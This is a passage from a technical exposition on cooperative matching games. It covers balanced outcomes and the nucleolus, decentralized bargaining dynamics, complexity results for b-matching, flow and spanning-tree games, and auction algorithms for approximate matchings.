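Balanced outcomes are also the allocations that are in both the core and the *prekernel*, an older idea from cooperative game theory. An allocation is in the prekernel if, for every two players i and j, the smallest excess of any coalition with i but not j equals the smallest excess of any coalition with j but not i. The *kernel* relaxes this condition for players who get only what they could make alone, but in matching games the two sets are the same.

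If i and j trade with each other in a core allocation, the smallest excess among coalitions with i but not j belongs to i alone or to i and another possible partner. This excess equals i's payoff minus i's outside option. The prekernel condition for i and j therefore requires them to gain equally over their outside options. If i and j don't trade with each other, the condition holds automatically, because each belongs to a coalition with zero excess that leaves out the other, either with their own partner or, if unmatched, alone.

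The nucleolus is always in the prekernel. If the smallest excess among coalitions containing i but not j were larger than among those containing j but not i, moving a little money from i to j would raise the smaller of the two. Only the excesses of these coalitions would change, so the new allocation's excesses, sorted from smallest to largest, would be lexicographically greater than those of the nucleolus, contradicting its definition. When the core is non-empty, the nucleolus is therefore a balanced outcome.

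Kleinberg and Tardos proved in 2008 that a balanced outcome exists exactly when a stable one does, and gave a polynomial-time algorithm that computes the whole set of balanced outcomes. The algorithm builds on Aspvall and Shiloach's method for inequalities with at most two variables each, a form that the core conditions in a matching game share. If one balanced outcome is enough, the minimum-balance algorithm can find the nucleolus.

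Faigle, Kern and Kuipers had already found a polynomial method that also works when the core is empty. It finds an allocation in both the prekernel and the least core for any game where a polynomial algorithm can find the coalition with the smallest excess, and in a matching game a matching algorithm can do so. The method repeatedly transfers money between two players whose smallest excesses differ, and after every O(n²) transfers it takes a step based on linear programming. Könemann and colleagues point out that the prekernel can consist of several disconnected pieces, so it is not obvious that a point in it is easy to find.

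### Taking turns to renegotiate

The transfers suggest how players could reach a balanced outcome by themselves. Suppose that the partners are already fixed and the pairs take turns. In each turn, a pair looks up its current outside options and splits the rest evenly. Starting from the leximin allocation, the four-player market develops like this:

| Pair | Outside options | Left to split | New payoffs |
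|---|---|---|---|
| u1 and v1 | 40 and 0 | 30 | 55 and 15 |
| u2 and v2 | 0 and 55 | 45 | 22.5 and 77.5 |
| u1 and v1 | 32.5 and 0 | 37.5 | 51.25 and 18.75 |
| u2 and v2 | 0 and 58.75 | 41.25 | 20.625 and 79.375 |

The payoff of u2 starts 10 too high, then is 2.5 too high, then 0.625. The error is divided by four in each round, so it is less than one cent after ten rounds, though it never reaches zero.

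Rochford showed that a version of this process converges from two special starting allocations. Azar and colleagues studied a version in which a pair also splits a shortfall evenly, unless that would give a player a negative payoff, in which case that player gets zero. They proved that this version converges from any starting allocation and with any order of turns, as long as every pair keeps getting turns. If the matching is optimal and the core is non-empty, the limit is a balanced outcome.

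The proof lists the excesses of all single players and edges from smallest to largest, then adds them up with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. When a pair changes its split by some amount, every affected excess rises or falls by exactly that amount, and the smallest of them rises. Its weight is larger than all the later weights together, so the weighted sum rises even if every other affected excess falls. The sum cannot rise without limit, so the changes shrink to zero.

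The smallest weight is 1/2^(n+m), so the bound on the number of turns is exponential. Ignoring constant factors, every pair comes within ε of an even split after at most (W/ε) · 2^(n+m) turns, where W here is the largest edge weight. In the four-player market, W is $110,000, so for a tolerance of $10 the bound is 11,000 × 128, or about 1.4 million turns. Twelve turns are enough when bargaining starts from the leximin allocation. Azar and colleagues did not know whether the exponential bound could be improved.

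The outcome also depends on whether pairs renegotiate at the same time or take turns. In the market where every seller can make 100 with every buyer, suppose one seller has 30 and the other has 70. If both pairs renegotiate at the same time, the sellers keep swapping payoffs forever. If they take turns, the first pair to renegotiate matches the other pair's price and the process ends.

If players stop bargaining early, when every pair is within ε of an even split, two players who don't trade with each other may still be able to gain nε by doing so, up to a constant factor. With 10,000 players, a tolerance of $10 per pair guarantees only that no such gain exceeds $100,000.

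Fixing the partners in advance is a strong assumption. If u1 and v2 are partners in the four-player market and the other two players are unmatched, the process gives u1 40 and v2 70 and stops, although u1 could make 70 with v1. Azar and colleagues suggest that players first find the best matching through a separate process, using messages that we can read as offers. But *A Natural Dynamics for Bargaining on Exchange Networks* (2009) objects that players who have already committed to a partner lose their bargaining power.

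The process needs only local information. Each pair has to know the weights of its own edges and what its other possible partners are getting. *Distributed bargaining in dyadic-exchange networks* (2014) proves convergence for a continuous-time version in which each player uses information from at most two edges away.

### Choosing partners and prices together

Bayati, Borgs and colleagues (2010), in *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks*, let the partnerships emerge from the bargaining. Everybody negotiates with all their neighbours at once, and each round has three steps:

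1. Each player tells each neighbour what they currently expect to get elsewhere.
2. Each player makes each neighbour an offer, which is the neighbour's outside option plus half of what the two could make beyond both outside options. If they could make less than the two outside options together, the player offers whatever exceeds his or her own, or nothing.
3. Each player compares their stated outside options with the best offers from other neighbours, and moves them a fraction κ of the way towards those offers.

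With κ = 1 and all outside options starting at zero, these are the best offers in the four-player market:

| Round | u1 | u2 | v1 | v2 | Best offers to u1 and v2 come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 50 | 35 | 55 | each other |
| 2 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 77.5 | v1 and u2 |
| 3 | 58.75 | 18.75 | 11.25 | 81.25 | v1 and u2 |
| 4 | 51.25 | 26.25 | 18.75 | 73.75 | v1 and u2 |
| 8 | 50.31 | 21.56 | 19.69 | 78.44 | v1 and u2 |

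In the first round, u1 and v2 prefer each other because their edge is the heaviest. In the next round, v1 outbids v2 for u1, and u2 outbids u1 for v2, so all four players now prefer their partners in the maximum-weight matching. The offers then approach (50, 20, 20, 80).

A value of κ below 1 prevents the endless swapping that simultaneous changes can cause. Bayati and colleagues prove that the process then always converges, and that its resting points correspond exactly to the balanced outcomes if there are any. If the largest edge weight is 1, it takes at most

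1 / (πκ(1 − κ)ε²)

rounds until every stated outside option is within ε of the offer that supports it. For κ = 1/2 and ε = 1%, that is about 12,700 rounds, whether the market has ten players or ten million. A round takes O(m) steps in total, and each player's share of the work depends only on how many neighbours they have.

The bound does not depend on the size of the market because, in each round of bargaining, a pair's offers change by no more than the largest change in the outside options around it. Baillon and Bruck had proved a general theorem about repeated steps of this kind, with the same bound for any number of variables. Bayati and colleagues also used the theorem to show that a version of the turn-taking process, in which all pairs adjust together and only part of the way, converges in polynomial time.

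Finding the right partners can take much longer than getting the offers nearly consistent. The right partners are guaranteed to emerge within O(n⁴/g²) rounds, where g is the amount by which the best matching beats the next-best one, including matchings with half-weighted edges. For the four-player market with κ = 1/2, this bound is about 440,000 rounds, although the right partners emerge after two updates. With 10,000 players, n⁴ is 10 quadrillion. If two matchings tie for best, g is zero and the guarantee no longer applies, because some player always has two equally good offers. In a two-sided market, adding small random amounts to the weights almost always breaks such ties.

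### Where bargaining becomes slow

Bargaining can be much slower when one partner in each pair gets a larger share of what exceeds the outside options, perhaps because he or she is more patient. Solutions with uneven splits still exist whenever the core is non-empty, but Bayati and colleagues construct markets where players can take exponentially many rounds to find the right partners. This happens even in two-sided markets where the sellers have only slightly more bargaining power than the buyers and g does not shrink as the market grows.

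If a central program fixes the best matching first, a different local process finds an approximate solution in time polynomial in the size of the market and 1/ε. The methods of Kleinberg and Tardos and of Faigle, Kern and Kuipers do not extend to unequal shares, so Bayati and colleagues conjecture that finding an exact solution is computationally hard.

All of these processes assume that players report their outside options honestly, but a player can gain by lying. In the four-player market, if v1 falsely claimed an offer of 20 from someone else, the bargaining would settle at about (36.7, 13.3, 33.3, 86.7). Buyer v1 would gain 13.3, and u2, who never deals with v1, would lose 6.7. Bayati and colleagues acknowledge that their players do not act strategically. The players also cannot tell when the right partners have emerged, because they know neither n nor g. A pair that signs a deal early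 changes the options of everyone who remains.

### Trial and error

*Evolutionary dynamics and equitable core selection in assignment games* (Nax and Pradelski, 2012) describes a bargaining process that needs no reports. Each player knows only their own payoff and *aspiration level*, the least they would currently accept. Players from opposite sides meet at random and make bids, and they become partners if both expect to gain, even if this means leaving a current partner. A player who stays single sometimes lowers their aspiration level. All amounts are multiples of a smallest unit, such as a dollar.

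This process reaches the core with probability 1 from any starting point. The proof constructs a sequence of meetings that leads there, partly by following alternating paths of tight edges as the Hungarian method does. The sequence always has some chance of happening, so it happens eventually, but the theorem does not bound how long that takes. When players react only to their current payoff, the time can grow exponentially with the number of players. Players who remember a reservation value can reach the core in polynomial time if all the goods are alike.

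Trial and error alone can end at any core allocation, so it does not favour fair ones. Nax and Pradelski therefore add occasional random shocks to the payoffs, with large shocks much rarer than small ones. An allocation where somebody barely prefers their partner to an outside option breaks down after a small shock, while one with wider margins lasts longer. As shocks become very rare, the market spends almost all its time at core allocations where the smallest gain over an outside option is as large as possible. Nax and Pradelski call this set the least core, but it is narrower than the least core defined earlier, which is the whole core whenever the core is non-empty.

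In the four-player market, the only such allocation is the nucleolus. In Shapley and Shubik's market with three houses, these allocations form a line segment. Two sellers get $5,667 and $333, as in the nucleolus, but the third can get anything from $3,667 to $4,333. Nax and Pradelski say that in the selected allocations, each pair splits the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs the core allows them. Their theorem does not prove this, since only the midpoint of this segment is balanced.

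### When one player can have several partners

If each player has at most one partner, balance ensures stability. Driessen proved in 1998 that the kernel of an assignment game lies inside the core. Azar and colleagues similarly found that in general graphs with a non-empty core, no two players can gain by leaving if the players use a best matching and every pair is balanced.

*A note on the non-coincidence of the core and the bargaining set* (Atay, Núñez and Solymosi, December 2025) shows that this is no longer true when firms can hire several workers. Its example has two firms with two jobs each and three workers, and every worker can make 1 with either firm. There are more jobs than workers, so the only core allocation gives each worker 1 and the firms nothing. But the kernel also contains the allocation that gives each firm 1 and each worker 1/3. This allocation is unstable, because a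 firm and two workers get 5/3 together but could make 2 by themselves. It is still in the kernel because every player has an equally strong complaint against every other.

The core and the kernel still overlap in these markets, because the nucleolus is in both. But players who only even out their complaints may settle on an allocation that a firm and its workers would want to leave.

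## Which changes to the game make the problem hard?

The firms in the last example differ from the sellers of houses only in that a firm can have two partners. In a *b-matching game*, each player i can form at most b(i) partnerships. A coalition's worth is the largest total weight of edges that its members can use without exceeding anybody's limit. On a two-sided graph, flow algorithms still find the best set of trades quickly. But several questions about dividing the money that were easy in the assignment game have no known polynomial algorithm here.

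The game has two versions. In the *once-only* version, each edge counts at most once. In the *repeated* version, two players can trade several times, as when a factory sends several truckloads to the same shop. If a seller and a buyer each have a limit of 3 trades and one trade is worth 10, together they can make 10 in the once-only version and 30 in the repeated one. On a two-sided graph, both versions always have a core allocation.

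### The optimal duals are only part of the core

In the repeated version, the dual program puts a price x(i) on each of player i's *slots*, meaning each partnership that i's limit allows:

minimize the sum of b(i) · x(i) over all players,

where x(i) + x(j) ≥ w(i,j) for every edge and no price is negative.

Player i then gets b(i) · x(i). This allocation is always in the core, as in the assignment game, because the prices cover every edge. These allocations form the *Owen set*, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1975 for a model of production.

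In the assignment game the Owen set is the whole core, but here it can be much smaller. Suppose seller u has two units to sell, buyer v wants only one, and a trade is worth 1. Neither can earn anything alone, so every division of the 1 is in the core. The dual minimizes 2x(u) + x(v) subject to x(u) + x(v) ≥ 1, and its only solution is x(u) = 0 and x(v) = 1, so the Owen set contains only the allocation that gives everything to v. The leximin and leximax core allocations give each player 1/2, so a method that searches only the optimal dual solutions cannot find them.

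This happens because the dual assigns prices to slots, not players. Seller u has a slot to spare, so losing one would not reduce the market's total value, and the price of a slot is zero. But u can withdraw both slots at once, and then v earns nothing either. The Owen set is the core of an assignment game in which every slot is a separate player that can leave on its own, so u's two slots compete for v.

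The core and the Owen set can become the same in a larger market. With two such sellers and two such buyers, for example, either seller could supply both buyers, so no core allocation pays the sellers anything.

### Testing the core is a knapsack problem

The edge test also fails when players can have several partners. If every trade is worth 1, and a seller with two units gets 0.6 while two buyers get 0.5 each, the seller has no reason to leave with either buyer alone. But the three of them get 1.6 in total and could make 2 on their own.

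Gangam, Taherijam and Vazirani (2025), in *On the Core of the b-Matching Game*, proved that deciding whether an allocation is in the core of the repeated version is *co-NP-complete*, even on a two-sided graph, so the edge test probably has no simple replacement there. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a coalition that receives less than its worth. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. Like all the hardness results below, this one rules out a polynomial algorithm only if P and NP differ, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Biró, Kern and colleagues had shown in 2018 that the core test is co-NP-complete in the once-only version.

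The proof for the repeated version translates the *knapsack problem* into a game. In the knapsack problem, each item has a size and a value, and the question is whether some selection fits into a bag of capacity C and has a total value above A. The game starts as a *star*, which is a graph where one central player is linked to all the others, the *leaves*. Each item becomes a leaf:

- For an item of size c and value a, the leaf has a limit of c, each trade with the centre is worth a + 1, and the leaf gets c(a + 1) − a.
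- The centre has a limit of C and gets A.

If a coalition uses all of a leaf's slots, the leaf raises the coalition's worth by *a* more than it raises the members' total payoff. If any slot stays idle, the coalition loses *a* + 1 and would do better without that leaf. A coalition can therefore gain by leaving exactly when some set of items fits into the bag and has a total value above *A*.

Take a bag of capacity 5, a goal of A = 6, and three items: P with size 4 and value 5, Q with size 3 and value 4, and R with size 2 and value 3. The leaves get 19, 11 and 5, and the centre gets 6. These are the coalitions that include the centre:

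| Leaves | Total size | Total value | Worth | Receives | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 5 | 24 | 25 | 1 |
| Q | 3 | 4 | 15 | 17 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Q, R | 5 | 7 | 23 | 22 | −1 |
| P, R | 6 | 8 | 28 | 30 | 2 |
| P, Q | 7 | 9 | 29 | 36 | 7 |
| P, Q, R | 9 | 12 | 29 | 41 | 12 |

The centre, Q and R are the only group that would gain by leaving, and Q and R are also the only items that fit together and are worth more than 6.

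The payoffs add up to 41, but the star can make only 29, so this is not yet an allocation. We therefore add two players. One has 9 slots, can trade with every leaf for 36 per trade, and gets 289. The other has 5 slots, can trade with the centre for 7 per trade, and gets 29. The payoffs now add up to 359, which is also the worth of the grand coalition. The added players receive so much that a coalition breaks even with one of them only if it fills all that player's slots. This uses up every slot of either the leaves or the centre, so they cannot trade with each other. Any coalition that can gain by leaving is therefore still inside the original star.

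The star by itself is easy if the payoffs add up to its worth. Gangam and colleagues show that an allocation is then in the core exactly when no leaf gets more than it adds to the worth of the whole star. The leaves compete for the centre's slots, so a leaf adds at least as much to a smaller coalition that includes the centre as it does to the whole star. If no leaf gets more than it adds to the whole star, such a coalition's excess (its payoffs minus its worth) never rises as the missing leaves join one at a time. The excess ends at zero, so it cannot have started below zero. In the table, the payoffs exceed the star's worth, so the excess ends above zero and the argument fails.

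The knapsack problem is hard only when the numbers in it are large, because a standard method solves it in about n × C steps for n items and capacity C. The proof therefore does not rule out a fast core test for games with small limits. If every item has size 1, the problem is trivial, because the best choice is the C most valuable items. This is why the core test stays easy in a job market where firms hire many workers but each worker takes one job. For each firm, we compute what it would gain by hiring each worker at their current payoff, add up the largest gains within its limit, and check that the firm already gets at least this total.

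### From the core test to leximin

A second construction turns the core test into a question about fairness. It starts with the allocation p being tested and a number M larger than every payoff and edge weight. Each player i gets one more slot and a new partner, who can trade only with i, and only once, along an edge of weight 2M − p(i). For example, if M is 50 and p gives i a payoff of 6, the new edge has weight 94. This edge is heavier than any of i's others, so every best b-matching uses it.

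If every player receives M, then each old player i and their new partner together receive 2M, which is the weight of their edge plus p(i). This leaves player i exactly p(i) to cover trades with the other old players. Gangam and colleagues prove that these equal payoffs are in the core of the new game exactly when p is in the core of the old one.

If equal payoffs are in the core, they are both the leximin and the leximax allocation. We could therefore use an algorithm for either rule to carry out the core test, by running it on the new game and checking whether all players get the same payoff. This makes both rules NP-hard. Their first steps, maximizing the lowest payoff for leximin and minimizing the highest for leximax, are NP-hard for the same reason. The argument also applies to the min-spread rule, since equal payoffs have a spread of zero.

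### Three partners each are enough

Könemann and colleagues (2022) proved that computing the nucleolus is NP-hard in the once-only version. It remains NP-hard even on two-sided graphs where every player has a limit of 3, every edge is worth 1, and nobody has more than seven possible partners.

The construction starts with any two-sided graph and adds five helpers for each player. Each resulting group of six has three players on each side, and all nine pairs across the two sides can trade. Every player can therefore fill their three slots within their own group, and an equal split gives each player 1.5. Each trade brings in 1 and uses two slots, so at the equal split a coalition's excess is half the number of slots its members leave unused. This excess is 0 for a complete group and 1.5 for a single player.

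The answer depends on whether some of the original players could trade among themselves and leave no more than two slots unused.

- If they cannot, the smallest excess among the coalitions that are not yet fixed is 1.5. No allocation can improve on this, because the average payoff is 1.5 and somebody always gets that or less. The equal split is the nucleolus.
- If they can, their excess is 0 or 1. Moving a little money from the helpers to the original players raises the smallest excess, so the equal split is not the nucleolus.

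Finding such a set of players is NP-hard. The proof is a reduction from the well-known problem of choosing triples from a list so that every element appears in exactly one chosen triple.

Large limits do not cause this difficulty. In the repeated version, if everybody on a two-sided graph has the same limit b, each coalition does best by using every edge of its best matching b times. Its worth is then b times its worth in the assignment game, so the leximin allocation, the nucleolus and the whole core are also multiplied by b. Könemann and colleagues prove the case b = 2 for the nucleolus. In the once-only version, a player needs three different partners to fill three slots, which links the players into larger groups that do not break up into pairs.

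For two-sided graphs, the border looks like this:

| Limits | Once-only version | Repeated version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for everybody | nucleolus polynomial | same game |
| 1 on one side, any on the other | nucleolus polynomial | same game |
| 2 for everybody | nucleolus unresolved in 2022 | nucleolus polynomial |
| 3 for everybody | nucleolus NP-hard | nucleolus polynomial |
| any | core test co-NP-complete, nucleolus NP-hard | core test co-NP-complete, leximin NP-hard |

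The second row covers the job market and comes from a 2010 algorithm by Bateni and colleagues. A partial result for the once-only version falls between the second and third rows. Könemann and colleagues show that if everybody on one side has a limit of 2 but only k players on the other side do, only coalitions of at most 2k + 3 players matter. The number of these coalitions is polynomial for any fixed k but grows quickly. With 100 players and k = 3, there are about 2 trillion coalitions of up to nine players.

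Higher limits can also help. In the unit triangle, the core is empty because only one pair can form. If each player can have two partnerships, all three pairs form, and giving each player 1 is stable. In general graphs, the repeated game always has a core allocation when every limit is 2, because doubling the limits turns half-weighted edges into whole ones. With other limits the core may be empty, but Xiao and colleagues extended the 2/3 guarantee for general graphs to players with several partners. In the repeated game, this follows from treating each slot as a player, because the guarantee then holds for every coalition of slots, including all the slots belonging to any group of players.

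### Computing fair allocations inside the Owen set

*Equitable Core Imputations for Max-Flow, MST and $b$-Matching Games* avoids the hardness by applying leximin and leximax only to the Owen set, which linear programming can describe. A footnote compares this to the streetlight effect, where someone searches under a lamp because the light is better there. Each rule still selects a single allocation, by the earlier averaging argument.

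For b-matching games, the algorithm adapts the clock from the leximin algorithm for assignment games. To shift a component, it raises the price of every slot on one side and lowers the price of every slot on the other by the same amount. In a component that can move, both sides have the same number of slots, so the total payoff does not change. A player with three slots gains three times as fast as the price of each slot rises, so if that player is the poorest, the component must shift at a third of the clock's speed. The running time is O(m^(2+o(1))), the same as Vazirani's bound for assignment games.

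Restricting the rules to the Owen set can produce an allocation that is far from fair compared with the rest of the core. In the market with seller u and buyer v, the Owen set contains only one allocation, so both rules give everything to v. This is one of the two most lopsided allocations in the core, which also contains the even split. The restriction is easier to defend if slots could actually leave separately, for instance if each belonged to a different department with its own budget.

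In a *flow game*, each player owns one pipe in a network. A coalition's worth is the largest flow that its pipes can carry from a source to a sink. Fang and colleagues showed in 2002 that testing whether an allocation is in the core is co-NP-hard in these games, and the leximin and leximax core allocations are NP-hard to compute.

An optimal dual solution gives each point in the network a height, from 1 at the source to 0 at the sink. A pipe's payoff is its capacity times the drop in height along it, or zero if the height does not fall. If the whole drop happens at one bottleneck, each pipe there gets a payoff equal to its capacity, and the other pipes get nothing.

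In the Owen set, the owner of a pipe with spare capacity again gets nothing for it. Suppose one main pipe of capacity 10 leaves the source and feeds two pipes of capacity 1, and all the pipes after them have capacity 10. The game is worth 2, and nothing flows without the main pipe, so the allocation that gives its owner all 2 is in the core. But the main pipe has a price of 0 in every optimal dual solution, because it is never full.

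The leximin algorithm for the Owen set works as follows:

1. Compute a maximum flow and merge the points that must have the same height. The network that remains has no cycles.
2. Give each pipe that every maximum flow fills a length of 1 divided by its capacity. Give the other pipes a length of zero.
3. For each pair of points whose heights are already fixed, find the longest path between them through points whose heights are not. Divide the drop in height by the length of the path. The result is the payoff that each full pipe on the path gets if they all get the same.
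4. Choose the path where this payoff is lowest, fix the heights along it, and return to step 3.

Suppose one route has three pipes of capacity 1 and a separate route has two pipes of capacity 4. The first route has length 3, so its pipes get 1/3 each. The second has length 1/2, so its pipes get 2 each, and the payoffs add up to the total flow of 5. Finding a longest path is NP-hard in general, but it is easy in a network without cycles, and the whole algorithm takes O(mn²) steps. If every pipe has capacity 1, the Owen set is the whole core, and the algorithm finds the true leximin core allocation.

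In a *spanning-tree game*, the players share the cost of connecting themselves to a common supplier. A core allocation charges no coalition more than it would cost to connect on its own. If n players form a chain from the supplier and each link costs 1, the core includes the allocation that charges the farthest player the whole cost, although charging everybody 1 looks fairer. In these games too, testing whether an allocation is in the core is co-NP-hard, and the leximin and leximax core allocations are NP-hard to compute.

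The dual has a charge for every group of players, who must pay for at least one link that leads out of the group. The charges of all the groups that a link leads out of can total at most the link's cost, and the members of a group can divide their charge as they like. Because there are exponentially many groups, the algorithm uses the ellipsoid method, with a maximum-flow calculation to find violated conditions. *Equitable Core Imputations for Max-Flow, MST and $b$-Matching Games* leaves open whether a combinatorial algorithm exists. A slightly more general combinatorial algorithm, which considers only a chosen set of players, would also solve the fractional set cover problem exactly, and no combinatorial algorithm is known for that.

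The Owen set is smaller than the core here as well. In one example with eight players and a total cost of 6, a core allocation can charge three players 2 each, but no allocation in the Owen set charges those three more than 5.5 in total.

### Public roads and convex games

Computing the nucleolus is also NP-hard in flow games with arbitrary capacities, but not when every capacity is 1. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Flow Games with Public Arcs*, extend the second result to networks where any coalition can use certain public links. Public links can leave the core empty. Suppose two private roads with different owners lead to a public bridge that can carry one unit. Each owner could deliver the unit alone, so each demands 1, but there is only 1 to share. The nucleolus gives each owner 1/2.

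A 2006 algorithm by Potters and colleagues required a non-empty core. The algorithm by Lu and colleagues works whether or not the core is empty and, like Ebert and Ellerbrock's method for matching games, searches directly for the worst-off coalition that is not yet fixed. It labels each link with whole numbers, chosen so that the labels of a fixed coalition add up to zero. It then starts from a minimum-cost flow and looks for the lowest-cost change whose labels do not add up to zero. Tracking the exact sum could take too many steps, so the algorithm tracks only the remainders after division by several small primes. If the sum is not zero, at least one of these remainders is not zero either. The algorithm runs in polynomial time but relies on the ellipsoid method. No combinatorial algorithm is yet known for the case of an empty core.

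Convex games, where a player adds at least as much to a coalition as to any smaller part of it, are another easy class. The only previously published polynomial algorithm for their nucleolus used the ellipsoid method. *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (Maggiorano, Sosso and Stauffer, 2025) gives a combinatorial, strongly polynomial algorithm instead. Every convex game has at least one coalition whose payoff is the same throughout the least core. The algorithm splits the game into two smaller convex games, one for this coalition and one for the remaining players, and repeats the process on each. In a smaller game, a coalition can still cooperate with players from the other part if it pays them what the nucleolus gives them.

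One of their examples has four players. Players 1 and 2 can make 3 by themselves, or 6 with either of the others. Players 2 and 3 can make 3, with or without player 4. All four can make 10, and every other coalition makes nothing. The least core gives players 3 and 4 exactly 2 each, which leaves 6 for players 1 and 2. Player 2 could work with player 3, pay him 2 and keep 1, while player 1 has no such option. Player 2 therefore gets 1 first, and the two split the remaining 5 evenly, so player 1 gets 2.5 and player 2 gets 3.5. An unpublished manuscript by Kuipers had proposed a shortcut that checks only coalitions with all of the other players or none of them. It misses player 2's option of working with player 3 alone, so it would give players 1 and 2 the same amount.

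The new algorithm computes the least-core value faster than Kuipers's approach by a factor of n³, but computing the nucleolus still takes O(n³p³) requests for a coalition's worth, where p is the number of requests needed to find the coalition with the smallest excess. With the best combinatorial method that Maggiorano and colleagues cite, p is n⁵, so the bound is n¹⁸. For ten players, that is 10¹⁸ requests, compared with only 1,024 coalitions. Ignoring constant factors, the bound drops below 2ⁿ, the number of coalitions, only at about 126 players. They estimate a bound of at least n²¹ for the older ellipsoid algorithm, but call the comparison preliminary because neither bound is likely to be tight.

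## What does approximation save, and what does it cost?

An algorithm can often run faster if it is allowed to give each coalition slightly less than it could make on its own. An *additive* error lets each pair fall short by up to a fixed amount of money e, and a *multiplicative* error lets it fall short by up to a fraction ε of what it could make. There are auction algorithms for both kinds of error.

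### Bids that rise by a fixed amount

Bertsekas (2023), in *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions*, reviews a method he first proposed in 1979. Each house has a price, which here means the amount its seller gets beyond his own valuation. All prices start at zero, and the buyers who have no house take turns to bid. In a simple version, a turn looks like this:

1. The buyer works out the profit from each house, which is the weight of the edge minus the price. If no profit is at least e, the buyer drops out with nothing.
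2. Otherwise, the buyer takes the most profitable house and raises its price by e.
3. If another buyer held that house, he or she loses it and has to bid again.

The auction ends when every buyer has a house or has dropped out. Each buyer's profit is then within e of the best available, because their last bid lowered it by e and the other prices have not fallen since. In the four-player market with e = 4, there are only four bids:

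| Bidder | Profit from u1's house | Profit from u2's house | Bids on | New prices of u1 and u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 70 | – | u1 | 4 and 0 |
| v2 | 106 | 100 | u1 | 8 and 0 |
| v1 | 62 | – | u1 | 12 and 0 |
| v2 | 98 | 100 | u2 | 12 and 4 |

The matching is optimal and the payoffs are (12, 4, 58, 96), but u1 and v2 together get 108, which is 2 less than they could make.

No pair can be short by more than e. If buyer j is within e of the best choice, j gets at least w(i,j) − x(i) − e for every seller i, so

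x(i) + x(j) ≥ w(i,j) − e.

If a coalition's best matching has k pairs, the coalition can therefore gain at most ke by leaving. The same bound applies to the grand coalition, so the auction's matching is worth at most ke less than the best one. If the weights are whole numbers and e is below 1/n, this difference is less than 1, so the auction's matching must be optimal. The payoffs may still be slightly outside the core, but the earlier shortest-path method can then compute exact core payoffs.

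In a market with 5,000 trading pairs and e = $10, a coalition might gain $50,000 by leaving, but that is only $10 per pair, which may not cover the cost of leaving.

A small e can make the auction very slow. Suppose three buyers want two houses and every trade is worth $100,000. The buyers keep outbidding each other until one drops out, which takes about 200,000 bids with e = $1. Bertsekas calls this a *price war*. In his version of the auction, buyers raise the price until the house is worth e less to them than their second choice, but this only halves the number of bids here.

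His remedy is to run the auction with a large e first and then reuse the prices with smaller and smaller values of e. *The equivalence between two classic algorithms for the assignment problem* (2018) describes a version that starts with e near the largest weight C, stops once e is below 1/n, and takes O(nm log(nC)) time in total.

### Bids that rise by a percentage

*Multiplicative Auction Algorithm for Approximate Maximum Weight Bipartite Matching* (Zheng and Henzinger, 2023) changes only the size of the bid. Each bid raises the price by a fraction ε of the edge's weight. With ε = 10%, v1's bids on u1's house raise its price by 7 and v2's raise it by 11. A buyer can bid on the same house only about 1/ε times before its price uses up the whole profit. The algorithm therefore takes O(m/ε) steps, however large the weights are, and finds a matching worth at least 1 − ε times as much as the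 best one.

*Scaling Algorithms for Approximate and Exact Maximum Weight Matching* (Duan, Pettie and Su, 2011) gives an algorithm for graphs that are not two-sided that takes O((m/ε) log(1/ε)) steps. Like the exact scaling algorithms, it starts with coarsely rounded weights. The edges it matches in early stages are heavy, so even a coarse error is a small fraction of their weight. Each stage needs only about 1/ε rounds of price changes, while an exact algorithm may need many more to find its last few improvements.

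Auctions also need little memory, because they store only a price for each house and a partner for each buyer, and can reread the edges from disk. In the *semi-streaming* model, where memory is roughly proportional to the number of players, O(1/ε²) passes over the edges are enough for a two-sided graph. Chen (2026), in *Faster Semi-Streaming and Dynamic Approximate Maximum Weight Matchings in General Graphs*, nearly matched this for general graphs with O((1/ε²) log(1/ε)) passes. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 330 passes for ε = 10%, compared with 10³⁹ under the previous bound that did not depend on n. A month earlier, *Improved Pass Complexity for Semi-Streaming Matching in General Graphs* (2026) had announced the same bound for weighted graphs but left the proof to a later manuscript.

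Approximate matchings are also easier to update. In Zheng and Henzinger's auction, sellers can leave and new buyers can arrive, and the total time is still O(m/ε), where m now counts every edge that ever appears. For general graphs, Chen's algorithm maintains a near-best matching as edges are added, in total time close to linear in m for any fixed ε.

### From approximate prices to an approximate core

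The multiplicative auction also produces approximate dual prices. When it ends, the prices at the two ends of each edge add up to at least (1 − ε) times the edge's weight and, if the edge is matched, at most (1 + ε) times its weight. Unmatched players have a price of zero.

The matched pairs' prices may add up to slightly more than the pairs make, so we scale each pair's two prices down to match the money available. No price falls by more than a factor of 1 + ε, so the two ends of every edge still get at least

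(1 − ε)/(1 + ε)

of its weight. By the same argument as for the edge test, every coalition gets at least this fraction of its worth. With ε = 1%, that is 98%, and no money moves from one trading pair to another.

The one exception is that two players joined by a very light edge may get nothing. To sort the bids quickly, Zheng and Henzinger drop edges that weigh less than ε/n times the heaviest edge, which barely affects the total. With 10,000 players, a heaviest edge of $1 million and ε = 1%, the algorithm drops edges worth less than $1. Keeping them would require a slower sort, which adds at most a logarithmic factor to the running time.

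In a general graph, the algorithm of Duan and colleagues assigns some prices to blossoms rather than to individual players, so the prices are not an allocation. We can instead run the auction on the doubled graph from the emptiness test, add the prices of each player's two copies, and scale these sums so that they total the weight of a near-best matching in the original graph. Every coalition then gets at least about (1 − 3ε)W/F of its worth, where W is the weight of the best matching and F is the weight of the best fractional matching. If the core is non-empty, W = F and this fraction is about 1 − 3ε. We cannot reliably use this method to test whether the core is empty, because the difference between F and W may be smaller than the error.

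An approximate matching can also lose money. If the best trades in a market are worth $100 million, a matching within 1% of the best can lose up to $1 million, however the proceeds are divided. The additive auction avoids this loss when e is small enough to make the matching exact.

### How much time does this save?

Consider a two-sided market with a million players, 10 million edges and weights up to 1,000,000. The step counts again leave out constant factors:

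| Algorithm | Error | Running time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertsekas, with shrinking e | none | nm log(nC) | 400 trillion |
| Fredman and Tarjan | none | mn + n² log n | 30 trillion |
| Duan and Su | none | m√n log N | 200 billion |
| Chen and colleagues (2022) | none | m^(1+o(1)) | 10 million × unknown factor |
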